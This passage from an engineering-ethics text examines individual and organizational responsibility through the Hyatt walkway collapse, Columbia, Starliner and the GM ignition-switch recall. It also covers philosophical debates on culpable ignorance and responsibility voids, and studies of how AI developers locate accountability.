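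This could easily have become a problem of many hands, since the fabricator, the technician, Duncan and Gillum had each played a part. Gillum's seal made it much harder for him to blame the others, because under Missouri law an engineer who sealed plans was responsible for the whole engineering project unless he expressly disclaimed part of it. After a 27-day hearing, a state commission found Duncan, Gillum and their firm grossly negligent. Missouri's licensing board filed its order revoking Gillum's registration on 22 January 1986, according to the Wisconsin Department of Regulation and Licensing, which had also registered him. Duncan and the firm also lost their right to practise in Missouri, and all three lost their appeal in 1988.

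No manager had overruled an engineer at the Hyatt. Gillum's engineering seal gave him the power to stop the project, but he did not do the work that would have shown him he needed to. The case is therefore good evidence that a seal can establish who is accountable for a failure, but weaker evidence that it prevents one.

Most American engineers do not have even this power. State laws commonly exempt engineers who design products for the manufacturer that employs them, so most product engineers never need a licence. No licensed engineer had to seal the design of Challenger's boosters, and Lund did not have to risk a licence when he changed his recommendation. Manufacturers can argue that they test prototypes before selling a product, whereas a building is usually the only one of its kind. That is a fair reason to treat products differently, but it assumes that managers act on the tests. Thiokol's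 managers recommended launching Challenger despite the results of the company's O-ring tests at 50°F.

### An independent technical authority

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia prompted a proposal to give the power to an office instead of an individual. Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. NASA's photo analysts saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had caught the damage clearly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced three separate attempts to have the military photograph the shuttle in orbit:

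1. The head of the photo analysts asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, the day after the launch.
2. A manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, whose employees were worried, asked Lambert Austin at NASA, who telephoned the Defense Department.
3. The Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike, asked its co-chair Rodney Rocha to pursue the matter. He wrote to his own engineering managers on 21 January: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

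On the morning of 22 January, Hale also contacted the Defense Department, and the military began planning the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, then tried to find out who wanted them. She asked several managers whether there was a "requirement" for them, and none knew of one. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

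The engineers took this as a final answer to their own request, although it was partly a response to other requests. They also heard that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked what that meant, most of them shrugged. They needed pictures to assess the damage, but they had to show that it might be serious before they could get any. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

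The team continued its analysis without pictures, using a computer model called Crater. The foam was 400 times larger than the standard piece in Crater's database. The engineers concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight, but stressed how uncertain they were. On 24 January, the Mission Management Team heard a short spoken summary and asked no technical questions. Columbia broke up on 1 February as it returned to Earth, killing all seven crew members.

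Managers said afterwards that engineers with a safety concern had been obliged to raise it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that managers had a corresponding and perhaps greater obligation to give engineers a workable way to do so. Rocha could have sent his e-mail, but he had already raised the matter. Ham could have settled the confusion by asking the team analysing the strike. It is less clear that the pictures would have saved anyone, and Tim Furniss, reporting on the investigation in 2003, wrote that this was unknown.

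Ham also had support from an engineer, Calvin Schomburg, an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, who told managers that the damage would be a matter for maintenance after landing. Because engineers disagreed, a rule to follow their judgment would not have settled the question, but a rule requiring proof of safety would have, since nobody had shown that the wing was intact. The Board concluded that NASA had instead required engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, as it had before Challenger.

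The Board blamed the structure of the agency for much of this. The Shuttle Program controlled the schedule, the budget and the safety requirements, and it could waive those requirements. The program's safety staff largely depended on it for money. The Board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority, which NASA headquarters would fund directly and which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this body would grant waivers to technical standards, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently check that a shuttle was ready to launch. Lawrence Mulloy could not then have waived his own launch constraint six times before the Challenger accident.

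An independent safety office helps only if its staff know enough to form their own view and have a duty to act on it. NASA's most senior safety official, Bryan O'Connor, worked at headquarters, outside the Shuttle Program, but when he heard about the possible request for pictures, he left the decision to the shuttle managers. NASA later created separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. According to NASA's February 2026 summary, the latest annual report of its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel still listed technical authority among the sources of the agency's biggest challenges.

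### Formal dissent and Starliner

NASA also has a procedure for individuals who disagree with a decision. They can support it anyway or register a formal dissent. If they dissent, they and the decision-maker write up the dispute and take it to the next level of management, and if necessary as far as the head of the agency. A dissenter does not have to win the argument in the meeting, and managers cannot easily claim later that nobody told them. If Thiokol's objections had gone up this way in 1986, they would have reached Arnold Aldrich.

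The 2024 test flight of Starliner, Boeing's capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, is a recent example of how NASA handles disagreement. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off on 5 June for a mission of eight to 14 days. As they approached the station, five thrusters failed, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. Four of the thrusters started working again, and the capsule docked. NASA and Boeing then argued for much of the summer about whether the astronauts should return in Starliner.

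NASA finally decided against bringing the astronauts home on Starliner. The capsule landed empty in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, another Starliner thruster failed during the return, leaving one thruster with no backup. If that one had failed too, a crew on board would have died. The return flight supported the caution of the people who had wanted to keep the astronauts off Starliner.

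NASA nevertheless chartered an independent investigation, and published its report on 19 February 2026. NASA also classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators had interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to engineers. Some felt that NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. One compared arguing against the prevailing view to "pushing a rock uphill". Others described yelling in meetings. The mission managers published no agenda, so people felt they had to attend every meeting in case it decided how the crew would return.

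Some of the pressure came from NASA's policy of seeking two companies that could carry astronauts, so that it would not depend on SpaceX alone. Jared Isaacman, the agency's administrator, accepted that this goal had influenced engineering decisions. Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026) reports that he also blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

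The decision to launch is harder to defend than the decision about the return. Thrusters had failed on Starliner's two earlier flights, both uncrewed, and NASA accepted the risk of further failures without resolving whether the thrusters could overheat. This looks like the normalization of deviance that Diane Vaughan described at NASA before Challenger. NASA also knew less about Starliner than it had about the shuttle, because it was buying a service and had left much of the development to Boeing. Aerospace America reports that the investigators concluded this "limited touch" approach left NASA without the knowledge it needed to certify the capsule with confidence. A technical authority without that knowledge has little basis for challenging the contractor's assurances.

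Starliner is mixed evidence about dissent. Rocha had kept his strongest objection to himself, whereas many people at the Starliner meetings objected loudly, and the cautious side prevailed. But objecting took a considerable toll, and it was unclear who had to answer the objectors. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel thought NASA should have declared a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" soon after the docking, which would have made it clearer who had the authority to decide. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* quotes panel member Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut, on the alternative of treating Starliner as "no-go for return" until engineers knew how to keep the failures from recurring. This would have placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to use the capsule.

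At first, the panel commended NASA's handling of the mission in its report on 2024, according to Tribou in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. The astronauts were safe, but a good outcome is weak evidence that an organization listens to dissent, and the meetings probably looked better from outside than to the engineers in them.

Isaacman promised "leadership accountability", but when reporters asked what this would mean in practice, he announced no specific changes. He did commit NASA to understanding and correcting the causes of the failures before flying another crew on Starliner. In June, Spaceflight Now's *NASA Boeing committed to Starliner 1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reported that NASA and Boeing were still working through the investigators' findings, and that the next flight, without a crew, could be as much as a year away.

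## Does not knowing excuse people in a large organization?

A procedure for dissent helps only people who know that something is wrong, and many people who contribute to a disaster do not know. Arnold Aldrich, for example, could not act on Thiokol's objections to launching Challenger because nobody told him about them. Whether such ignorance is an excuse depends partly on how it came about.

### How organizations keep people from knowing

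"Structural secrecy" is Diane Vaughan's term for how division of labour, hierarchy and reporting rules keep people from knowing what others in the organization know. The word "secrecy" is slightly misleading, because nobody has to hide anything. Psych Safety's summary of her book on Challenger explains that knowledge that looks damning in hindsight was spread across groups at the time, and that each group's view of it was reasonable given its position.

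Specialised language is one cause of not knowing. In the National Archives, Vaughan read an exchange between a member of the Rogers Commission and a NASA manager who had pushed for the launch. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she realised that the Commission had not understood the language NASA's people used, and so had not understood how they made decisions. The same can happen between colleagues. An engineer may say "acceptable risk" to mean that someone has analysed a hazard and signed a form, while a director may take it to mean that the hazard is small.

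Doubts also get lost in summaries. Suppose an engineer writes a 40-page report on a seal, with three reservations about the tests. Her manager reduces it to one slide, and the head of department reduces the slide to one line on a list of 60 items: "Seal tests complete, risk acceptable." Nobody has lied, but the director cannot tell from the list that the engineer had reservations about this item.

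Reporting rules specify what people must pass on, and therefore what they can keep to themselves, as happened with O-ring erosion at NASA. Sending everything to everyone would not solve this, because people who receive hundreds of messages read only the ones they expect to matter. An investigator may later find the unread messages in the archive and conclude that the whole department knew.

Structural secrecy explains why people did not know something, but it does not show that they are blameless. People write the summaries and the reporting rules, and a director who receives a summary can always ask to see the 40 pages behind it.

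### When is ignorance a person's own fault?

Philosophers disagree about how strict the knowledge condition for blame is. Michael Zimmerman, in a 1997 article, and Gideon Rosen, in articles from 2003 and 2004, defended a strict version. They argued that people who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for their ignorance. That requires an earlier fault that led to the ignorance, such as a failure to check. If they committed that fault out of ignorance too, the same test applies to it. On this view, people are to blame only if the chain of faults leads back to something they did while knowing it was wrong.

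Suppose a plant supervisor installs a defective valve because she never opened the supplier's warning. On the strict view, she is to blame if she realised she ought to read it but went home instead. If she mistook it for an advertisement, she is not to blame, unless that mistake resulted from something else she knew she should not have done. Rosen concluded that we rarely know enough about people's past thoughts to tell whether their ignorance resulted from a knowing fault, so we should rarely be confident in blaming anyone who acted from ignorance. He applied this to moral ignorance too, so someone who knows all the facts but sincerely believes the act is permissible may also have an excuse.

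On the wider view, people can be to blame for failing to know what they should have known. In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher rejected what he called the searchlight view, on which people are responsible only for what they are aware of. He argued that people can be responsible for a wrong they did not notice if they had evidence of it and their own attitudes and traits made them fall below a standard that applied to them. An example is a supervisor who never opens warnings because safety paperwork bores her. In a 2008 reply to Rosen, William FitzPatrick argued that people are to blame for their ignorance when it results from vices such as overconfidence, laziness or a lack of curiosity, and they could reasonably have been expected to do something about it.

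The strict view is fair in one respect, since it seems harsh to blame people for not doing what they saw no reason to do. But it gives the best excuse to those who think least about their duties. Under it, a supervisor who notices the warning and puts it off deserves blame, while a colleague who never thinks to read warnings does not. An organization that judged its staff this way would reward a lack of curiosity. The wider view avoids this problem, but it is easy to say that someone "should have known" after an accident, when it is clear which message mattered.

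Thompson offers a standard for organizations that reduces the problem of hindsight. He holds that ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and that the standard for negligence should depend partly on how much is at stake. Executives can be at fault without having foreseen a particular subordinate's act, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. If a company pays its drilling crews to finish quickly, its executives should expect some of them to skip safety procedures, even if they cannot say which crew or which procedure. An executive who took reasonable precautions against such shortcuts would still have an excuse.

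### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014, General Motors began recalling small cars because their ignition keys could slip out of the "Run" position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and could also disable the airbags. GM eventually recalled 2.59 million cars. Bloomberg (2015) reported at least 124 deaths linked to the ignition switch. GM had acknowledged 15, in crashes where the switch may have kept the front airbags from inflating.

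GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade. His team interviewed over 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents. Much of the detail also comes from a statement of facts that GM admitted to the U.S. Department of Justice in 2015.

The fault lay in a small plunger and spring that held the key in place. GM required a twisting force of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the key out of "Run", but the switch repeatedly fell short in tests in 2001 and early 2002. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for it, wrote to the supplier that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told it to carry on. According to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for 'switch from hell' falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014), Valukas had "no question" that DeGiorgio knew he was approving a part below specification.

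Drivers soon reported that their cars had stalled. From November 2004, GM opened six engineering inquiries in about five years, and engineers took possible fixes to committees. Valukas (2014) explained in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that one committee included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle because they were supposed to recognise when a problem in one system affected another. In March 2005 the committee was shown two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM closed the first inquiry that month because no fix represented "an acceptable business case". The company later rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

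The committees weighed the cost because they thought a stall was an inconvenience rather than a safety problem. The engineers who investigated the Cobalt, one of the affected models, in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail when the key moved. In his Senate testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas (2014) called this amazing. One manager argued that losing the power steering and brakes was dangerous enough to justify a fix at any cost, but he lost the argument.

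In April 2006, DeGiorgio approved a switch with a longer plunger, which held the key much more firmly. Against GM's normal practice, he kept the old part number. An earlier modification to the same switch had received a new number, as Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* notes. Nobody could now tell the good switches from the bad ones without taking them apart. Employees at GM therefore held separate pieces of the explanation:

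- Some had understood since at least 2001 that the airbags would not work if the ignition was off.
- Many knew by 2005 that a driver could turn off the engine by bumping the key.
- DeGiorgio had changed the switch in 2006, and several other engineers had received e-mails about it.
- An engineer who began tracking airbag failures in 2007 saw that they stopped with later cars and wondered whether the switch had changed.

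According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), DeGiorgio denied in 2009 that he had made any change, and the unchanged part number misled investigators for years. People outside GM found the danger with less information. In April 2007, researchers at Indiana University studied a crash in Wisconsin that had killed two teenagers. They suggested that the airbags had failed because of the key's position, and cited GM's bulletin to dealers about the switch. A GM lawyer sent the study to the company's safety investigators in July 2012.

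Structural secrecy accounts for part of this delay. According to Insurance Journal (2014), the engineers who received the e-mails about the new switch apparently did not understand what they meant. But some of the ignorance was created deliberately. In 2005, a senior manager kept the word "stall" out of the dealer bulletin to avoid attracting the attention of the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. A dealer who searched for "stall" would therefore not find the bulletin, and only about 430 customers received the key insert it recommended.

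The belief that stalling was not a safety problem is also hard to excuse. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, criticised Valukas for leaving out that GM's recall committees had treated stalling as grounds for recalling other models in May 2004. In March 2010, GM recalled Cobalts because a different fault could cut the power steering, which the ignition switch also did.

GM's recall procedure passed a suspected defect from investigators to a weekly review, then to two more groups, and finally to three vice presidents. Valukas criticised the company's "byzantine committee structures". His witnesses described meetings where people gave the "GM nod", agreeing that someone should act and then doing nothing (GM Authority, 2014), or the "GM salute", crossing their arms and pointing at other people.

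By May 2012, ignorance no longer explained the delay in the recall. Engineers had visited a scrapyard in March, noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned and measured the force with fishing scales. A second visit, with better equipment, confirmed their suspicion. The investigators still did not put the switch into the formal recall process, because they first wanted to know why newer cars were unaffected and to have a remedy and enough parts ready. No employee could report a defect to the regulator until the vice presidents had decided that one existed. People at GM could therefore know about the danger for months before the company formally decided that there was a defect. The recall came about 20 months later, and at least one more person died in the meantime.

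GM dismissed 15 employees and disciplined five. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Brutally tough' GM report sheds new light faulty ignition switch* reports that none of them were top executives. The company later paid $900 million to settle the criminal case, in which prosecutors charged no individuals. WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety 'Failures,' But Questions Remain* reports that GM also stopped letting one person alone order a change to a part.

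### The engineer, the lawyer and the chief executive

Even on the strict view, DeGiorgio is to blame for knowingly approving a switch below specification and knowingly departing from GM's practice on part numbers. He is less clearly to blame, on that view, for the deaths. If he thought that a weak switch would only annoy customers, and had never knowingly avoided finding out more, he could plead ignorance of the danger. He told Valukas that he did not remember authorising the new switch. If that was true, his denial in 2009 was not a lie, but he had created the confusion himself three years earlier.

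On the wider view, the engineer in charge of a switch that controls a car's electrical power should find out what happens when the power goes off, especially once he knows the switch is weak. Other employees already understood how losing power affected the airbags, so he could have found out by asking them.

The senior lawyer who advised GM's engineers on safety and recalls has a partial excuse. In 2005 this lawyer approved a press statement that acknowledged the stalling and recommended that drivers take unnecessary items off their key rings. The engineers had not connected the stalling with the airbags, and it would be harsh to expect a lawyer to do it for them. But on either view, the lawyer could no longer plead ignorance of the facts after the spring of 2012, when an engineering manager told the lawyer about the findings from the scrapyard. The lawyer did ask a vice president to push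 the matter forward, which was more than many others did, but a safety lawyer who knew that a defect could kill people had strong reason to insist on a recall.

A newly hired lawyer is a more sympathetic case. In July 2012 the lawyer asked colleagues why GM had not recalled the Cobalt, and they replied that the engineers were still working on a solution. The lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could. ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, points out that junior lawyers tend to rely on the normal chain of command unless they are nearly certain of a problem. The lawyer had asked the right question and received a reassuring answer from people who knew much more, so both views support excusing the lawyer.

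Mary Barra became chief executive in January 2014, a few weeks before the recall. Valukas found that she and other top officials had known few details about the switch. On the strict view, she is to blame for the delay only if she had knowingly neglected to look into such problems, and there is no public evidence that she had.

Thompson's standard is harder for Barra to meet. She had run GM's product development since 2011, and she described the "GM nod" to Valukas's investigators herself. An executive who knows that people in her company agree to act and then do nothing should expect this to happen to a safety problem sooner or later. Barra's responsibility then depends on whether she took reasonable precautions against it in her earlier job. The same test applies with more force to her predecessors as chief executive, who had years in that post to change the committees, whereas she had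 weeks.

### What AI developers think is their business

At GM, much of the ignorance was about facts. Studies of AI developers describe a different kind, in which they know harm is possible but believe someone else is supposed to deal with it.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Much of the interviewees' work was modular, meaning each team built a self-contained part that others could use without knowing how it worked. Programmers have good reason to work this way, since nobody can understand every line of a large system. But the interviewees also tended to see themselves as responsible only for their own modules.

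Those furthest from the final product felt the least responsible. One compared himself to someone who builds pipe-making machines, and whose customer uses the pipes as gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who built a machine-translation demo from existing parts expected the next engineer to deal with bias, and thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. Closer to the users, a technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that program managers dealt with the customers, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

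Interviewees often lacked the knowledge to judge the harm, even if they wanted to. A student building software to detect cancer did not know how the X-ray machines produced his images. Other teams handed ethics forms to contractors. A user researcher who actually talked to customers said filling in the assessments was not his role.

They were not completely ignorant, however. One developer worked on a general-purpose AI framework, and when friends asked whether his work helped drones kill people, he felt he could not deny it. Another watched a client's videos of garment workers, who started at 6 a.m. and finished at 9 p.m., and realised that the software would record their breaks as idleness. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. She may have been the only one who had watched the videos, which suggests that seeing the people affected can matter more than a checklist.

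On the strict view, a developer who sincerely believes that downstream harm is not his job probably has an excuse, because he did not knowingly do anything wrong. On the wider view, it depends on whether that belief is reasonable. It often is when the module has thousands of possible uses. It is less reasonable when a developer can foresee a particular misuse and make it harder with little effort. One interviewee's team did this by removing tools that would have made it easy to turn software that detects faces into software that identifies them.

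The interviews show what developers felt responsible for, but not whether their systems did more harm as a result. Widder and Nafus found some participants through existing contacts, and 26 of the 27 identified as men. They also finished the study before ChatGPT appeared, and many companies have since started building on general-purpose models that other firms train. But other researchers have described a similar pattern. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) argued that engineers may see their duty as product quality and safety while managers may see theirs as financial, which leaves nobody responsible for wider effects. *Responsible AI Practices*, a more recent literature review by Ruster, lists four common barriers to responsible practice: modularity, organizational culture, the belief that technology is neutral, and a lack of power to act.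 Because it is a review, it mostly shows that researchers agree about the pattern rather than adding new evidence.

Widder and Nafus suggest that customers could routinely ask their suppliers how they obtained the data and paid the people who labelled it, as buyers of physical goods often do. This would make it harder for a developer to sincerely believe that how people will use a module is none of their business, even though it would not tell them everything about that use.

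### What the law counts as knowing

Courts cannot trace every defendant's ignorance back through a lifetime of choices. In negligence cases, they instead judge defendants by what a reasonable person in the same position would have known, which is close to the wider view. Many serious crimes require actual knowledge, though, which gives people in a large company a motive not to find out.

The doctrine of wilful blindness is meant to remove that motive. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A manager who suspects that a test failed and orders his staff not to send him the results could meet both requirements, but one who never thought about the test would not, however careless he was. Even on the strict view, the first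 manager is probably to blame, since he knows what he is avoiding and probably knows that he should not.

Structural secrecy creates a different difficulty, because each employee may know only one harmless-looking fact. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add such facts together. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer had withdrawn more than that by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank had filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and a second employee knew another part, the bank knew both. The appeals court reasoned that a company should not escape liability by dividing up its knowledge.

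This is known as the collective knowledge doctrine, and it has drawn considerable doubt. The lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that people had read too much into the case. The bank's conviction also required wilfulness, and the court looked for this in evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. On their reading, the case was closer to wilful blindness than to adding up innocent facts. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another federal appeals court rejected collective knowledge as proof that a contractor had knowingly made false claims to the government. The judges objected that the doctrine would let a plaintiff combine pieces of innocent knowledge from people who had never been in contact.

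The second court has the better argument where a crime involves deceit, since a company can hardly lie about something that nobody in it has understood. The first court's reasoning is stronger for a duty to report, where the company is expected to combine what its employees know. Prosecutors did not have to choose between the two in GM's case. They accused the company of concealing the defect only from the spring of 2012, when particular employees knew what the switch could do. To show that GM had known in 2007, they would probably have had to combine what its airbag specialists and switch engineers knew with what was in its customer-complaint files. They could have used that combined knowledge only against the company, because the doctrine does not attribute it to any individual employee.

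## Can a disaster be the organization's fault and nobody's in particular?

Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court can find that a company knew something that none of its employees fully understood. Some philosophers think blame can work similarly, leaving a responsibility void in which only the group is to blame. The best-known argument that such voids exist appears in Philip Pettit's 2007 article *Responsibility Incorporated* and relies on a voting paradox.

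### A launch that no engineer wanted

Suppose a board of three engineers has to decide whether to launch a rocket. The rocket is fit to fly only if the seals are sound, the software is ready and the weather is within limits. The table, adapted from Pettit's example, shows what each engineer believes.

| | Are the seals sound? | Is the software ready? | Is the weather within limits? | Should we launch? |
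|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Beth | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

If the engineers vote on the launch itself, they reject it unanimously. But suppose the rules require them to vote on each condition separately and to launch if all three pass. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so they launch. The seals leak and the rocket explodes. Beth and Carla were wrong about the seals, but they had checked them carefully and their mistake was reasonable.

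An organization can have good reasons for such a rule. Voting on conditions records why the board decided as it did and makes it harder for a member to approve a launch just because it is behind schedule.

Pettit argues that we cannot hold any of the three board members responsible for the launch, since they all opposed it, but he would hold the board responsible because it decided to launch. He called this the "problem of no hands". Braham and van Hees (2009) explain in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that he was worried about incentives, because if such gaps in responsibility exist, people can organize their work to avoid responsibility for any harm that follows.

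The pattern in the table is less unusual than it looks. If each engineer doubts one condition at random, the chance that all three doubt different ones is two in nine, or about 22%. On a board of nine, the chance that no condition is doubted by a majority is about 57%. Real engineers look at the same evidence, so their doubts probably cluster, which would make the paradox rarer. The paradox also depends on the voting rule, and cannot arise if one engineer's doubt about any condition is enough to stop the launch.

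### Could the engineers have stopped it?

All three engineers helped cause the launch. Each condition passed by a single vote, so each of the six "yes" votes was necessary. If Amir had voted "no" on the software, that condition would have failed two to one and the rocket would have stayed on the ground. Beth and Carla could each have stopped the launch in the same way. If there is a responsibility void here, it is because none of them did anything wrong.

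To stop the launch by voting, though, Amir would have had to say that he doubted the software when he did not. According to Duijf and Van De Putte, the dispute about Pettit's example depends on whether members may vote untruthfully. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees argue in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018) that they may, because voting strategically is a reasonable way to avoid contributing to an outcome. A member who could have voted strategically and did not can therefore be responsible for the outcome. They call Pettit's case a "normative void" because it arises only if a moral rule forbids such votes.

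An untruthful vote on a launch board puts a false report into the technical record, and a team may spend weeks repairing software that works. Most people would probably still accept a false vote if it were the only way to prevent an explosion, but there is usually another way. Amir could point out, before anyone signs, that all three of them think the rocket should not fly. For nobody to be to blame, the engineers must have had a good excuse for saying nothing. They might have one if they filled in separate forms at different sites and never saw the totals.

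### "Someone else would have done it"

People in organizations often deny responsibility by saying that someone else would have done the same thing in their place. Thompson calls this the excuse from alternative cause and objects that if it clears one person, it clears everyone. Someone who already believes that a disaster can be no individual's fault could accept that conclusion. But an engineer who signs an unsafe drawing and offers this excuse usually means that a colleague would have signed it and been to blame instead, and the same excuse would clear that colleague too.

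The excuse seems plausible partly because of the but-for test. Suppose five reviewers unanimously approve a design, and approval needs three votes. If any one of them had voted no, the design would still have passed with four votes. The test therefore implies that none of the votes caused the approval, even though the design passed only because of them.

The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") avoids this result. Under it, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The votes of reviewers 1, 2 and 3 were enough to approve the design, but the votes of 2 and 3 alone were not, so reviewer 1's vote was a cause. Every reviewer belongs to at least one such set of three, so every vote passes the test. In an example from Braham and van Hees, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two could have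 managed it, and it would be odd to say that none of them helped.

The NESS test can go wrong if we apply it to people's plans instead of what they did. In another of their examples, one assassin poisons a victim, and a second has decided to shoot only if the first does not. The second assassin's plan would have been enough to ensure the death, but he never fired, and it would be strange to call him a cause of it. Likewise, the replacement engineer would have signed the drawing but did not, so the engineer who did sign it cannot shift responsibility for signing to that colleague.

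Braham and van Hees blame a person for an outcome only if she contributed to it and had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. She need not have been able to prevent it. If two snipers each fire a fatal shot at the same victim, neither could have saved him by holding fire, but each could have avoided being one of his killers. Likewise, a reviewer who knows that the other four will approve a dangerous design cannot stop it with her vote, but she can refuse to approve it. The alternative has to be reasonable, so they would not blame a bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by seriously risking his life. A reviewer who risks an awkward meeting has a much weaker excuse, while one who risks her job is somewhere in between.

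This standard may seem too lenient, because the reviewer could meet it just by voting against the design, even if she could have stopped the design by calling the regulator. Braham and van Hees can reply that omissions count too, so her failure to call may also be a cause.

But counting omissions as causes implicates a great many people. If a man promises to water a neighbour's plant and forgets, the plant dies because he did not water it, but also because the Queen of England did not. Braham and van Hees leave the Queen out of the analysis, and accept that such choices rest on earlier moral expectations about who should act. In an engineering company, those expectations come largely from job descriptions and professional duties. The NESS test can show that a reviewer's vote mattered, but deciding which of a thousand silent employees should have spoken depends on those expectations.

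### When can a void arise?

In 2011, Braham and van Hees concluded that voids are unlikely in formal committees. Apart from the normative kind, they found only "epistemic voids", in which each member has a false but justified belief about the situation. Suppose the three engineers on the launch board all have good reason to believe the vote is a rehearsal. None of them sees any chance that a "yes" will lead to a launch, so none is responsible when it does. Braham and van Hees thought such conditions too peculiar to worry about.

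Their 2018 work covers any procedure that combines several people's choices, including a chain of separate decisions. It makes four main assumptions:

- The people involved can make their own decisions and tell right from wrong.
- They know the relevant facts about the decision, although they may be unsure what the others will choose.
- Every alternative open to them is reasonable, so nobody can plead that the price of refusing was too high.
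- Only individuals bear responsibility, and it depends on how their choices combine to produce the outcome. Their formal offices and their influence over one another do not count.

Under these assumptions, Braham and van Hees proved that no procedure with at least three possible outcomes can have all of the following features:

1. No one person can force any outcome.
2. Someone is always responsible for every aspect of the outcome.
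3. Everyone who is responsible for any aspect is responsible for the same aspects.

An organization that wants to rule out outcomes for which nobody is responsible, without giving one person all the power, must accept that a member can be responsible for one aspect of an outcome but not another. In one example, a hiring committee is split equally among three candidates, Alice and Ben, who are theorists, and Charlie, who is not. The chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a theorist, but not for the hiring of a man.

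Braham and van Hees think this drawback is worth accepting. They say a void after a corporate disaster such as the gas leak in Bhopal, India, would let "culpable managers off the hook". Strictly speaking, there is no void if the managers are culpable. But people have less reason to be careful if they expect investigators to accept that nobody was to blame.

Braham and van Hees also admit that their reassuring conclusion about committees is less convincing elsewhere. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each must choose between the same two places without knowing which the other will pick, and they miss each other. Braham and van Hees count this as a void because neither friend had a choice with a better chance of success. Two engineering teams could choose incompatible data formats in the same way. But colleagues can usually ask each other, and often someone has the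 job of setting the format. Such blameless failures should therefore be rarer inside a company than between people who cannot talk.

The assumption about knowledge is a more serious limitation. In many engineering failures, as at General Motors, people did not know what their choices would lead to. A proof that assumes they knew the relevant facts does little to show whether their ignorance excuses them.

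Scattered knowledge, as in the Delft case of the firefighters' suit, is probably the most plausible way for an organization to be at fault when no individual is. But if the company is at fault for not combining the information, someone there usually had the job of combining it or should have assigned that job. General Motors had a committee partly for this purpose, and its members could have asked what else stopped working when the engine did.

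A responsibility void could still arise if everyone reasonably believed that someone else was combining the information, or if the people who should have arranged for this left before anyone could have known it was needed. A company would need more evidence than a complicated organization chart to show that this happened. The Challenger disaster was not such a case, because several managers knew about the engineers' objections and had no adequate excuse for not acting on them.

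### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Michael Davis, who argued that Robert Lund should have kept his engineering hat on, thinks this debate starts from a mistake about responsibility. The title of *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces* (2010) adapts a vaudeville joke in which a farmer asks who is in his henhouse and a hobo stealing the eggs answers that there is no one there but the chickens. Davis thinks engineers who attribute a disaster to "technology" or "the organization" are giving much the same answer. The table summarizes his replies to seven arguments against holding engineers responsible.

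| Argument | Davis's reply |
|---|---|
| Too many people took part | Those who took part know what they did, even if outsiders do not |
| There were too many causes | Engineers can take on the job of investigating before they know who was at fault |
| Someone else would have done it | Ethical engineers would refuse too, and a possible replacement does not change who did it |
| The organization left no choice | An unattractive choice is still a choice, and superiors leave many engineering decisions alone |
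| One engineer cannot change a market | The profession can set standards that apply to every employer |
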